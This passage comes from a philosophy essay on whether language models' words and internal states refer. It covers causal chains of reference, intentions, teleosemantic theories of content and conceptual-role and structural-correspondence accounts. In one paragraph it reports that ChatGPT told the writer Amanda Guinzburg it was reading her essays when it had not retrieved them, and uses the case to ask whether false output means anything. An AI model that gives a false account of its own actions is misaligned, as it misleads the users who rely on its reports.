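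Suppose, however, that a user tells a chatbot her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat. The chatbot recommends termites, and its "Napoleon" plausibly refers to the aardvark. Koch can accept this, because the chatbot is continuing the user's practice instead of the historians'. He notes that a name learned this way keeps its reference only within the chat, since most models do not add prompts to their training data. But the emperor's name is spelled the same way, so something in the network has to distinguish the two uses. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, this is the role of concepts. If different patterns of activation do this, the remaining dispute is whether those patterns are concepts, or close enough to concepts.

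Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. He argues that models build vectors from statistics, which is probably not how people learn words. The training text may also record someone calling a beach ball red while looking at it, or someone apologising, and a text-only model can do neither. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that people who cannot apologise can still use names.

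Koch's reply answers both complaints, but one could still object that training preserves only patterns of words and not what the words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a population whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained on ours. They use this case against the view that a model's outputs are sensitive to whether people could understand them. It doesn't undermine Koch's view, because the other population's model would inherit that population's references, as speakers on Twin Earth do. Koch's reliance on what developers build models to do is a harder problem, since it may make reference depend on the developers' purposes.

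Green prefers a simpler argument, based on what J. L. Austin called a "phatic act", which is uttering words as words of a language with a grammar. Green could perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "The dog barks", without knowing what it means, as long as he was sensitive to the first word being a noun and the second a verb. His words would keep their ordinary Swahili meaning, whereas dust that settled in the shape of that sentence would contain no words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they too produce real words with their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "and" and "every", which don't name anything.

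Koch objects that phatic acts also require an intention. A competent English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said "go". Koch also invents a name, "Buguhajorishka", and supposes that, unknown to him, somebody is called that. He produces the name with perfect grammatical competence but does not refer to that person. Green could reply that "Buguhajorishka", as Koch uses it, isn't a word of any language Koch speaks. But to explain why "Peano" is such a word, Green would have to mention how people have used it, so his explanation would again depend on the chain of use.

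### What a word's history leaves undecided

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a history of use does not generally determine what a word refers to, even for people. He relies on the idea that a why-question asks why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only about one in ten of them. Untreated syphilis still explains why John has paresis and José doesn't, as long as José didn't have syphilis. In the same way, the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because people on Earth never came across XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every sample anyone called "water" also contained oxygen.

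Dretske faced the same choice between water and oxygen, and he appealed to how a learner responds to rust and air. Ostertag considers an appeal to experts instead. Chemists use "water" around oxygen as often as around H₂O, so he narrows the claim to what they say about pure samples in scientific discussion. That leaves unexplained how ordinary speakers manage to defer to exactly those uses. Chemists' own uses also vary. A chemist who asks for water means something more specific in an isotope-sensitive study than when preparing a warm bath for a reaction.

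Ostertag's argument succeeds against the claim that history alone settles reference, but whether it creates a special difficulty for machines is less clear. People settled that "water" refers to the liquid and not to one of its elements long before there were language models, however they did it. On Kripke's picture, a later speaker doesn't have to settle it again, and a child who learns the word today doesn't. The model's difficulty would be in joining the chain, which again raises the question of intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

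### Bats, kiwis and rackets

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a second argument for intentions, which doesn't depend on names. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her listeners have every reason to interpret her as saying something true. Her intention seems to have determined which kind of bat she was talking about. If a language model has no intentions, then on this argument nothing determines what it means by "bat", and its sentences containing the word have no definite content.

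Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this by claiming that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever meaning the writer had in mind. They also apply the point to Cappelen and Dever's principle. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and on that principle, if a famous boxer were the dominant source of the model's vector for the name, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling some other Muhammad his credit score.

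The claim holds only for the vector the network starts with. Later layers take the context into account, so "bat" has different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, that found separate clusters of vectors for the different senses of an ambiguous word. They use it to answer a reviewer's question about whether "kiwi" in "Kim won't eat the kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. If it means the bird, the model should also give a higher probability to words for other birds in the same position.

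The clusters show that a model can distinguish the two senses, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument seems to rule out. They do not yet show that the cluster determines what the word means. Sita's intention determined what her word meant even though the situation favoured the other reading. To test whether a model's internal state can do the same, engineers would need a case where its vector for "bat" falls in the animal cluster while the visible conversation suggests cricket. If the model went on to mention wings, its internal state would be playing much of the role that Sita's intention plays. Where neither the vector nor the text favours a reading, the word may have no definite meaning. Green does not see this as a serious problem, because people's words are sometimes ambiguous too.

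### Meaning without any mental states

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) set out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' sentences are meaningful, a sentence needs a communicative intention to be meaningful, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as for machines.

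Stone and Stojnić's evidence includes slips of the tongue. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" by accident. The sentence is false rather than meaningless, and a quiz would mark it wrong, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats". Stone and Stojnić conclude that what a word refers to depends on which item the speaker retrieved from their mental vocabulary and where that item came from. "Racket" is two words. The one for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. During training, a model's vectors for "racket" move apart because "serve" and "tennis" tend to occur near some uses of the word and "din" and "banging" near others. When the model later outputs the word, its internal state connects the output to one history or the other.

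Stone and Stojnić therefore explain the aardvark case differently. In their view, the pet's owner has created a new word with the same spelling as "Napoleon" rather than changing the old word's meaning. That would explain why nobody can understand "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" as a remark about both the emperor and the pet. Anyone who uses the old word, with or without an intention, uses it with the old meaning.

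The slip shows that a sentence can have a meaning that nobody intended on that occasion. It doesn't show that a system that never intends anything can produce meaningful sentences, because the person who said "rats" learned the word as someone who communicates on purpose. Stone and Stojnić reply that an automatic process selects words in people too, and that models acquire a comparable process from text. This is plausible for selecting words, and the separate clusters support it. It is harder to say whether learning a word can be equally automatic.

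Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention determines who "she" is in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," since either woman could be wearing the glasses. Stone and Stojnić hold that linguistic rules determine what a pronoun refers to. Their evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense, which suggests that a rule is forcing the interpretation. But on their theory, the rule depends on how the clauses are connected, for example as a comparison or as cause and effect. Where more than one connection is possible, as seems to be the case with Sita and Maya, something still has to determine which one holds.

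New names are another difficult case, because a model cannot inherit a name that nobody has used. When two researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to rename a historical figure and describe him, it wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. The researchers took the name to refer to Robespierre, and argued that it could refer to him only if the model intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who plays the same game. The friend means to describe the politician Paul Barras, but muddles the facts so badly that the description fits Robespierre. They think the friend's text is about Robespierre. This seems doubtful, since Luke's false belief about Peano did not make his words refer to Gödel. But the friend's case differs from Luke's because the name is new, and the description may fix its reference,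 which Kripke also allowed.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, when it had not retrieved them. Calling that statement false seems to presuppose that it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that readers give the sentence an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and then judge the sentence by that meaning. Their reply can account for any particular criticism, but it treats a model's output like the ants' trail, despite the model's long causal connection to human usage. It would be more convincing if they had shown that this connection makes no difference to what the words refer to.

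### Words that refer and states that might not

If a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, that fact about the word does not by itself show that any internal state of the model is about him. A photocopied biography of Peano also refers to him, and nobody concludes that some state of the photocopier is about him. Koch and Green both distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to, and both defend only word reference for models. Jumbly Grindrod similarly argued in 2024 that a model's outputs can have linguistic intentionality even if its internal states lack mental intentionality.

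Burge's example suggests how reference might pass from words to states, since his patient's belief is about arthritis partly because of how other people use the word. But the patient already has beliefs, and a machine would need some state that could play the same role. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a view on which chatbots can meet this kind of requirement but bare language models cannot, because the two have different purposes. On this view, a medical chatbot that has to recommend treatment needs a state that is correct only if the patient's skin is red. It can also share the concept of a headache with its users without having had one, much as Burge's patient shares the concept of arthritis with his doctor. A model whose only job is to continue text needs to track only which words are likely. It could answer that Richard I was king of England before John simply because sentences to that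 effect are common.

The contrast is less clear now that most chatbots are language models with further training. It also assumes that predicting text never requires a state that is about anything except text. Whether that is true depends on what function training gives a network's states, which we cannot determine from the history of a word.

Suppose engineers find a pattern of activation that occurs whenever a text concerns Peano, whether or not it contains his name. People copied the name from one another for well over a century, but training created the pattern from scratch, and a second model trained on the same text may use quite different numbers. Kripke's chain therefore explains why the output word refers to Peano, but not what the pattern is about. Cappelen and Dever's principle could apply to the pattern, because it depends only on where the information came from. But the information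 came from Peano and, more directly, from texts about him, so we must again choose between a distant source and a nearer one, as with rain and the weather report. A model can output "Peano was Italian", a true sentence about Peano, whether the activations that produced it are about Peano, the word "Peano", or nothing.

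## Content from selection: states are about what they were selected to track

A human heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only the pumping explains why people have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well had more surviving offspring, who inherited similar hearts. According to the selected-effects theory of function, pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander gave a standard definition of an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped their owners reproduce, and so led natural selection to keep the genes for that type of organ. Teleosemantics applies this idea to content. A state may correlate with both the rain and the weather report, but perhaps only one of these correlations explains why the state, or the mechanism that produces it, still exists.

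A heart defective since birth may never pump, but pumping is still its function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that accounts of function that leave out history deal badly with items that cannot do what they are for. If a heart's function were just its present contribution to the body, a heart that contributed nothing would have no function, and so could not count as defective. Traits can also lose their functions. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that evolved for flight, but more recent selection has kept them for other reasons, so a penguin that can't fly isn't defective.

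### How a function makes error possible

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and a monkey that hears the eagle call looks up. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, supposes that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the eagle calls. On an informational account, the call then seems to mean "eagle, cloud or aeroplane", which is the disjunction problem. But looking up at a cloud doesn't help a monkey. The call survived because looking up sometimes saved a monkey from an eagle, so the call is about eagles, and calls caused by clouds are false alarms.

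A calculation with invented numbers shows why selection might favour so many mistakes. Suppose that looking up always lowers a monkey's fitness by one unit, but also raises it by 200 units if an eagle is there. If p is the probability of an eagle, calling is worthwhile on average when 200p > 1, or when p is above 0.5%. Monkeys that called at every 1% chance of an eagle would do well even though 99 of every 100 calls were false. Papineau compares the calls to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although nearly all of them die without doing so.

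### Four accounts of what fixes the content

Teleosemanticists agree that a state's history fixes its content but disagree about which part of the history matters. Ruth Millikan focuses on how other systems use the state. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the bees that watch the dance then fly off to forage. Millikan calls the dancer the producer of the signal and the watchers its consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the system that controls the muscles. On her view, the signal's content is what had to be true for the consumers' behaviour to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers survived.

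*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) describes how this works for the bees. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, that flight benefited the bees when there was nectar at that distance and in that direction, so the dance is about nectar being there. The flight also required oxygen and normal gravity, as did every other flight. Millikan's theory has a rule that pairs different dances with different conditions, and some of her interpreters argue that this excludes from a dance's content anything that all the dances require equally.

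David Papineau's account of human belief begins with desires. A desire's content is the effect that evolution or learning selected it to produce, and a belief's content is the condition that ensures that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desire. For example, someone who wants lobsters puts traps in a bay because of a certain belief. The traps will catch lobsters if there are lobsters in the bay, so the belief's content is that there are lobsters in the bay. Papineau argues that this avoids a regress. If a state had content only because someone interpreted it by having a further thought, that thought's content would need explaining too. On his account, "interpreting" a state is just acting in a way that suits some condition.

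But nobody acts on one belief alone. The person with the traps also has beliefs about the tide and the boat, and even if all of them are true, a storm could wreck the traps. Papineau has proposed comparing sets of beliefs to find what each belief contributes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how to deal with the storm, since success also depends on background conditions the person may have no beliefs about.

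In Neander's theory, a state's content depends on what causes the state, not on what the state causes. Suppose natural selection favoured a visual system because red things made it go into a certain state. The state then represents red, and it misrepresents if something else produces it, as can happen in odd lighting. Light reaching the eye also causes the state, so Neander has to explain why the state isn't about light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to red things, not the other way round. Like Fodor's asymmetric dependence, this answer relies on a dependence that runs in only one direction. But Neander's dependence concerns why the system evolved, so we don't have to imagine breaking the law that connects red things to the state.

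Nicholas Shea doubts that brains divide neatly into producers and consumers, because their circuits are full of feedback and cross-connections. He starts instead with what the whole system achieves. An outcome is a system's "task function" if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and under varied conditions. The outcome must also help explain the system's present behaviour, through natural selection, learning from feedback, or the organism's own survival. Shea also accepts deliberate design, but not as a source of original content, since it depends on a designer's mind. A state's content is then the condition it correlates with, or structurally corresponds to, where that relation explains how the system performs its task.

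Shea illustrates this with an imaginary machine that runs along a straight line to a power source. Suppose the power source is at 10 metres. An internal register r tracks the machine's position, and another register t holds a target. The machine calculates

δ = t − r

and drives its wheels until δ is zero. At first t changes at random, but when the machine happens to reach the power source and recharge, t stays at its current value of 10. From then on, a machine placed at 4 metres moves forward, because δ is 6, and one pushed to 12 metres reverses, because δ is −2. Learning explains why it now reliably reaches the power source. If a fault makes r read 3 too high, the machine stops at 7 metres, where r is 10. It fails to recharge because r misrepresents where it is.

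In this example, learning creates a function directly. Millikan more often derives the functions of learned states from the evolved mechanism that does the learning. A baby's face-recognition mechanism evolved to track individual people, so when it learns the father's face, the new state has the function of tracking him. Shea accepts this for faces but not for general-purpose learning. Someone who hears a loon, a water bird, may learn the pattern of its song through a mechanism that evolved only to find patterns. The mechanism's function doesn't determine whether the new state should track loons, this particular loon, or a pattern of sound. If the person then acts on the song and learns from the results, the feedback can give the state a more specific function. Shea's version is more promising for machines, since they have no evolved mechanisms.

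### The frog that snaps at specks

Some frogs snap at anything small and dark that moves across their field of vision. The object casts an image on the retina, the nervous system goes into a certain state, and this state makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The object is usually an insect, but these frogs also snap at air gun pellets.

Millikan argues that the frog's state represents frog food, because snapping fed earlier frogs only when there was food in front of them. Neander argues that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to these features but can't detect whether an object is nutritious. Natural selection, on her view, can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Papineau holds that the state represents a flying insect. The three theories therefore disagree about when the frog is wrong.

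| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: frog food | Papineau: a flying insect | Neander: something small, dark and moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nourishing fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A flying insect with no food value | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| An air-gun pellet | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Frogs snap at hands only if they have brain damage, so on Neander's theory a healthy frog seldom makes a mistake. She regards this as an advantage, because it seems odd to find an error in a visual system that is working as it evolved to. Papineau replies that a healthy trait can fail because its surroundings are unhelpful. One example is a sperm that never meets an egg.

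Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes testing the rival theories empirically, which is a better way to choose between them than intuition. Schulte and Neander both argue that Millikan's contents fit badly with the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's surface features before deeper properties such as whether it is edible. This is a good reason to prefer Neander's content when explaining how the frog sees, but an explanation of how snapping keeps frogs alive has to mention food.

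The dog detector described earlier, which also fires for foxes at dusk, would divide the theories in the same way. If training kept the detector's "dog" unit because firing for dogs led to correct answers, a theory like Millikan's would make the unit about dogs and count its responses to foxes as errors. This would hold even if the unit would have fired for a fox just before training ended, because only the successes that actually shaped the unit count. Neander's theory would favour whatever visible outline dogs and dusk foxes share.

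The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that is harder for Millikan's theory to handle. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red, since the kimu would join a crowd of snorf holding a red flag.

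Papineau responds that the state's content depends on what else the kimu do with it. If the state only sends them uphill, we can reasonably say it represents safety from snorf. If it also helps them find apples and avoid blood, the condition that makes all these activities succeed is probably the presence of something red. This reply makes Pietroski's example less damaging, but it also means that a state's content can change when the system finds new uses for the state, even if its causes stay the same.

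### Whether selection leaves the content undecided

Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which of two contents a state has if those contents always occur together. Suppose that in a frog's pond, every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Snapping at one is then snapping at the other, so both descriptions fit the frog's evolutionary success equally well. Millikan can reply that only nutrition mattered to the frog's survival, and Neander can reply that only the visible features caused its response. Both replies offer a principled way to decide, but they assign the frog's state different contents.

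A related difficulty remains even if the properties don't always occur together, because selection favours a trait for a whole series of effects. In Neander's example, antelopes with a new form of haemoglobin absorb more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where better pasture improves their health and helps them reproduce. Each of these effects helped the new haemoglobin spread. In the same way, the frog's state helps it catch, swallow and digest an insect, and eventually have offspring. The state could therefore be about an insect, something to fill the stomach, or a source of nutrients.

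Papineau, who once thought the frog's state had no definite content, now believes he can choose among these effects. Pumping blood, circulating oxygen and keeping the body alive are all functions of the heart, but only pumping is specific to it, since the lungs may be at fault if oxygen fails to circulate. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system does its own job when it catches an insect, and if no nourishment follows, the stomach may be to blame. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) finds this answer incomplete. No other part of the frog has the job of excluding poisonous insects, so it is unclear why the system's specific function isn't to catch non-poisonous ones.

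Neander used male hoverflies to make a similar objection to Millikan's theory. A male chases females, but his ancestors' chases left descendants only if the female was fertile and no bat ate her before she laid her eggs. If the content includes everything that success required, the male's state represents a fertile female that no bat is about to eat. Millikan answers that a state can have such detailed content only if its producer is sensitive to signs of those details, and the hoverfly's eyes are not. Manolo Martínez disputes this answer, which also brings her theory closer to Neander's by making content depend more on what the producer can detect. Neander faces the opposite objection, as several critics argue that her way of excluding the light on the retina from the content fails.

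Martínez has also described the two sides as trading off how often a state is correct against how much a correct state is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frog snaps 100 times at small dark moving things, of which 80 are food worth 10 units of fitness each. If the state represents something small, dark and moving, it is correct all 100 times, but a correct state is worth only 8 units on average. If it represents food, it is correct only 80 times, but a correct state is worth 10 units. Both sets of figures are true of the frog's history, which gives no reason to prefer one.

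Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests that theorists should stop trying to choose between candidate contents. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right that a speck is passing but wrong that an insect is passing. Error is still possible because each candidate sets its own standard, but a state can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. The candidates are limited to conditions that helped explain past success, which include "insect" and "speck" but not "no insect". Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, likewise allows some indeterminacy but calls it "local, not holistic".

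This seems the most reasonable view of the frog. One difficulty is that people normally think of a representation as simply true or false, and Bergman accepts that a defender has to explain that practice. The view would be much less attractive for human beliefs, since someone who believes there is a fly in the soup doesn't merely believe there is a speck. Bergman argues that states that take part in inferences have definite contents even if the frog's state does not. If so, whether a machine's state has a definite content might depend on whether the machine reasons with it or uses it only for a single response.

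### Unicorns, quarks and new thoughts

No mechanism can have evolved because it tracked unicorns, which do not exist, or future events, which have not happened yet. Quarks are present everywhere, so selection could not have favoured a state for occurring only when they are present. A new scientific theory has no record of past success when someone first thinks of it.

Teleosemanticists reply that something new can get its function from the system that produced it. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been, and the colour's function is still to match the branch, because the mechanism for changing colour evolved to do that. A bee can perform a dance that no bee has performed before, and the others can still follow it to the nectar. Papineau doubts that anyone had ever thought "old tables make good toothpicks" before he wrote it down, but the thought has content because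 a general system for combining concepts produced it. A thought about unicorns could similarly combine the concepts of horses and horns.

The simple concepts still need functions of their own, and nobody supposes that there are genes for thinking about tables. Papineau appeals to learning, which keeps some responses and discards others according to their effects, and to habits of thought that parents pass on to their children without genes. This works best for things that people deal with often. The first physicists to think about quarks could perhaps build the concept from older ones, as "whatever particles explain these results". But the description would then largely determine what the concept was about, and descriptions can be badly wrong about what they are meant to pick out, as Luke's description of Peano was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no rival naturalistic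 theory has clearly explained how people think about quarks or democracy either. That is fair, but teleosemantics is still better supported for perception and simple signals than for abstract thought.

### States that help without being accurate

Another common objection is that evolution favours whatever works, whether or not it is true. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. The false belief led to water only by luck. Such beliefs were selected to match the monkey's behaviour to where the water is, and this one did not do that.

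A belief that helps because it is false is a harder case. Some psychologists have suggested that most healthy people overestimate their social standing and that only depressed people judge it accurately. Suppose the flattering belief evolved because it stops people from giving up. It then does its job when a person's standing is low, even though its content is that their standing is high. Papineau answers that the belief has two functions, just as large earlobes can help with both hearing and losing heat. It encourages people and it guides their actions, and the second function determines its content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they believe they are popular will be disappointed if the belief is false.

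The reply succeeds because beliefs about status can guide many different actions. If a state did nothing except encourage people, it would have no separate role in guiding action that could fix its content. A teleosemanticist would have to conclude that it was about whatever made the encouragement useful, or about nothing. The same applies to trained machines. Training may preserve a state because it accurately tracks something or because it leads to reward in some other way.

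### What an artificial system would need

None of these theories makes it part of having content that a system is alive or conscious. Taken together, they suggest three requirements for a state of an artificial system to be about something:

- There is a causal link between the state and the thing, perhaps through intermediaries, so that the state varies with the thing.
- A process of selection or learning kept the state, or the mechanism that produces it, because of that link.
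- Later parts of the system use the state, and their success depends on whether the link holds.

Each requirement excludes some states. Rust on a robot's casing varies with how often it has rained, but no process selected the rust for that reason. A unit in a network might respond to dogs by accident before any training, and so meet only the first requirement. After training, a unit might respond to dogs only as a side effect of doing something else, just as a heart makes a thumping sound as a side effect of pumping blood. If no later step in the network uses the unit's output, the unit can't affect whether the network succeeds or fails.

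Not all four theories would require every item on the list. Papineau asks what makes behaviour succeed rather than what causes the state, and Shea allows a structural correspondence in place of a correlation. Shea also requires the system to reach its outcome from a range of inputs, which excludes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. A plant that also closed them when the light changed would barely qualify. Tyler Burge objects that such standards are too low because plants and bacteria meet them, and he thinks attributing representations to these organisms explains nothing. Some teleosemanticists accept that plants and bacteria have representations. Others add a requirement. Peter Schulte, for example, proposes that a sensory system must be able to keep track of an object's size, colour or shape as viewing conditions change.

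Engineers can check the causal link and the later use with probes and interventions, but why training kept the unit is harder to establish. If every dog in the training photographs wore a collar, and no other animal did, a unit that responded to collars would have scored the same as one that responded to dogs. Testing the finished network on dogs without collars would show which of them the unit responds to now. That would do much to settle the content on Neander's theory, but on Millikan's, engineers would still need to ask whether the unit's past successes depended on the dogs or on the collars.

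## Content from internal organisation: inferential roles and matching structure

The meaning of "and" is hard to explain by its causes. Nothing causes thoughts of "and" in the way that dogs cause thoughts of dogs, and nobody introduced the word by pointing to a sample. The way people use the word explains its meaning much better. Someone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" will accept "it is raining and it is cold", and someone who accepts the longer sentence will accept both of the shorter ones. If a symbol in a machine took part in exactly these inferences, it would be natural to say that it meant "and", even if lightning had assembled the machine.

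Names also give a reason to look inside the system. Superman is Clark Kent, so both names trace back to the same man, yet a person can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, attributes the difference to the roles the two thoughts play in the person's reasoning. These roles help to explain behaviour too. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Block imagines that he and his double on Twin Earth each notice that their trousers are on fire beside a swimming pool, and both jump in. Block's thought is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ, so something else that their thoughts have in common must explain why they both jump.

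### The role of a state in reasoning

According to conceptual role semantics, a state has its content because of the part it plays in a system's perception, reasoning and decisions. That role includes what the state would do in situations that never arise, but not effects unrelated to reasoning, such as the effect of a happy thought on someone's immune system.

Block gives the example of a system that stores the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence affects the system in ways like these:

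- When the system also stores "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to add "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL".
- When it stores "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to add "FELIX IS NOT A CAT".
- When it needs to know whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

Scientific terms seem to work in a similar way. Physics students learn to use "force", "mass" and "momentum" together to solve problems. They don't learn to define these terms in more basic words, because no such definitions exist.

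Supporters disagree about how far a role extends. Block's roles stop at the skin, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman's also include seeing and handling things in the world. For Harman, a robot's state might be about dogs partly because dogs set it off, so external causes are already part of the theory. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that even a theory based on inference has to ground meaning in some interaction with the world. Only roles confined to the system could explain content by internal organisation alone.

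Inferential roles make it hard to explain error. Suppose a weak language model infers "proved that arithmetic is incomplete" from "Peano". If every inference helps fix a state's content, this one does too, so the model isn't wrong about Peano and its state just means something slightly different. A theorist could count only inferences that seem to hold by definition, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". But Block points out that "cat" and "dog" would then have the same meaning, since the same inferences hold for both. He suggests replacing exact sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. This makes it easier to compare two systems, but doesn't tell us which inferences are mistakes. Block calls the inferential-role approach more of a framework than a theory.

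### Learning roles from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use conceptual role semantics to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They think the argument assumes, without showing, that reference determines meaning. "Justice" is meaningful although there is nothing to point at. People who know what a postage stamp is can imagine one made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or one that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody has considered every possible stamp in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept depends on its relations to other concepts. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Because the concept is related to payment, people knew immediately when credit cards were introduced that they could buy stamps with them.

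A language model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has acquired part of the inferential role of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models can learn such roles from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text, just as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. They also mention a 1980 result showing that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a high-dimensional system from a one-dimensional record of it.

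These comparisons show that a limited record can contain a lot of information about its source, but not that any particular model has extracted it. Piantadosi and Hill agree that whether a model has done so is an empirical question. They add, contrary to teleosemantics, that a model's training data and training objective can't settle what its internal states mean, because only the relations among those states can.

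The argument is persuasive for "justice" and "postage stamp", but it applies less clearly to "Paris", which has a referent. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, and say that a concept's relations to other concepts can determine what it refers to. If so, the relations among a network's states should pick out Paris and not something else.

### When internal relations match relations in the world

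Structural correspondence is the most precise version of this idea. Let R be a relation among internal states and S a relation among things outside. The two structures correspond if there is a way of pairing each state a with a thing f(a) so that

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

Two structures can match even when the relations within them are quite different. In a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The relations of activity between cells therefore match the relations of distance between locations. According to some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this match to find a short path before the rat moves.

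Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues (2021) of three language models that had learned only from text. They gave the models prompts containing colour words and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional colour space. They found a modest but statistically significant match, in which words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations.

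### Too many matches

Suppose three states of a network have activations of 1, 2 and 5. Their order matches the order of three cities from north to south, and also the order of three people from oldest to youngest. The order therefore doesn't make the states about the cities rather than the people.

The same problem arises for calculators. In *Interpretational Semantics*, the philosopher Robert Cummins holds that a machine is an adding machine because its transitions match addition under an interpretation of its states. If someone enters 2 and 3, the machine displays 5. But suppose that each numeral n stands for 2ⁿ. The entries then stand for 4 and 8, the display stands for 32, and the machine has multiplied. Its buttons, gears and transitions are the same under both interpretations.

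Jerry Fodor objected to procedural semantics, as computer scientists often call their version of conceptual role semantics. He imagined a program that could serve either as a chess game or as a simulation of a war. The same change in the program's memory might stand for the loss of a bishop in the chess game or the loss of a tank in the war. Since the program goes through the same steps either way, the roles of its internal states can't determine which of the two it is about.

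The general form of the argument is older than computers. Bertrand Russell had held that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing beyond how many things there are. Any set of states with a relation R among them can be paired, in any way, with any equally large set of things. If a relation S is then defined to hold between two things exactly when R holds between the states paired with them, the two structures correspond perfectly. With 20 states and 20 things there are 20! pairings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and Newman's method produces a correspondence for every one. Few people noticed the argument until two philosophers revived it in 1985, as Votsis recounts in *Is Structure Not Enough*.

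Hilary Putnam extended this kind of argument to whole languages. Suppose Cy is the only doctor among Ann, Bo and Cy. We can reinterpret "Ann" as referring to Bo, "Bo" as referring to Cy, "Cy" as referring to Ann, and "doctor" as applying only to Ann. "Cy is a doctor" is still true and "Bo is a doctor" is still false. If we reinterpret every other word to fit, every sentence keeps its truth value and all the inferences between sentences remain valid. A complete description of the inferences would therefore not determine what any name refers to.

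### Whether richer structure helps

A natural reply is that real systems have much more structure than three ordered states. Suppose the gaps between activations matter as well as their order. Activations of 1, 2 and 5 have gaps of 1 and 3, so the states match cities 100 and 300 kilometres apart. They no longer match people aged 70, 50 and 40, whose ages differ by 20 and 10 years. They would still match people aged 70, 60 and 30, but each additional state or relation excludes more candidates.

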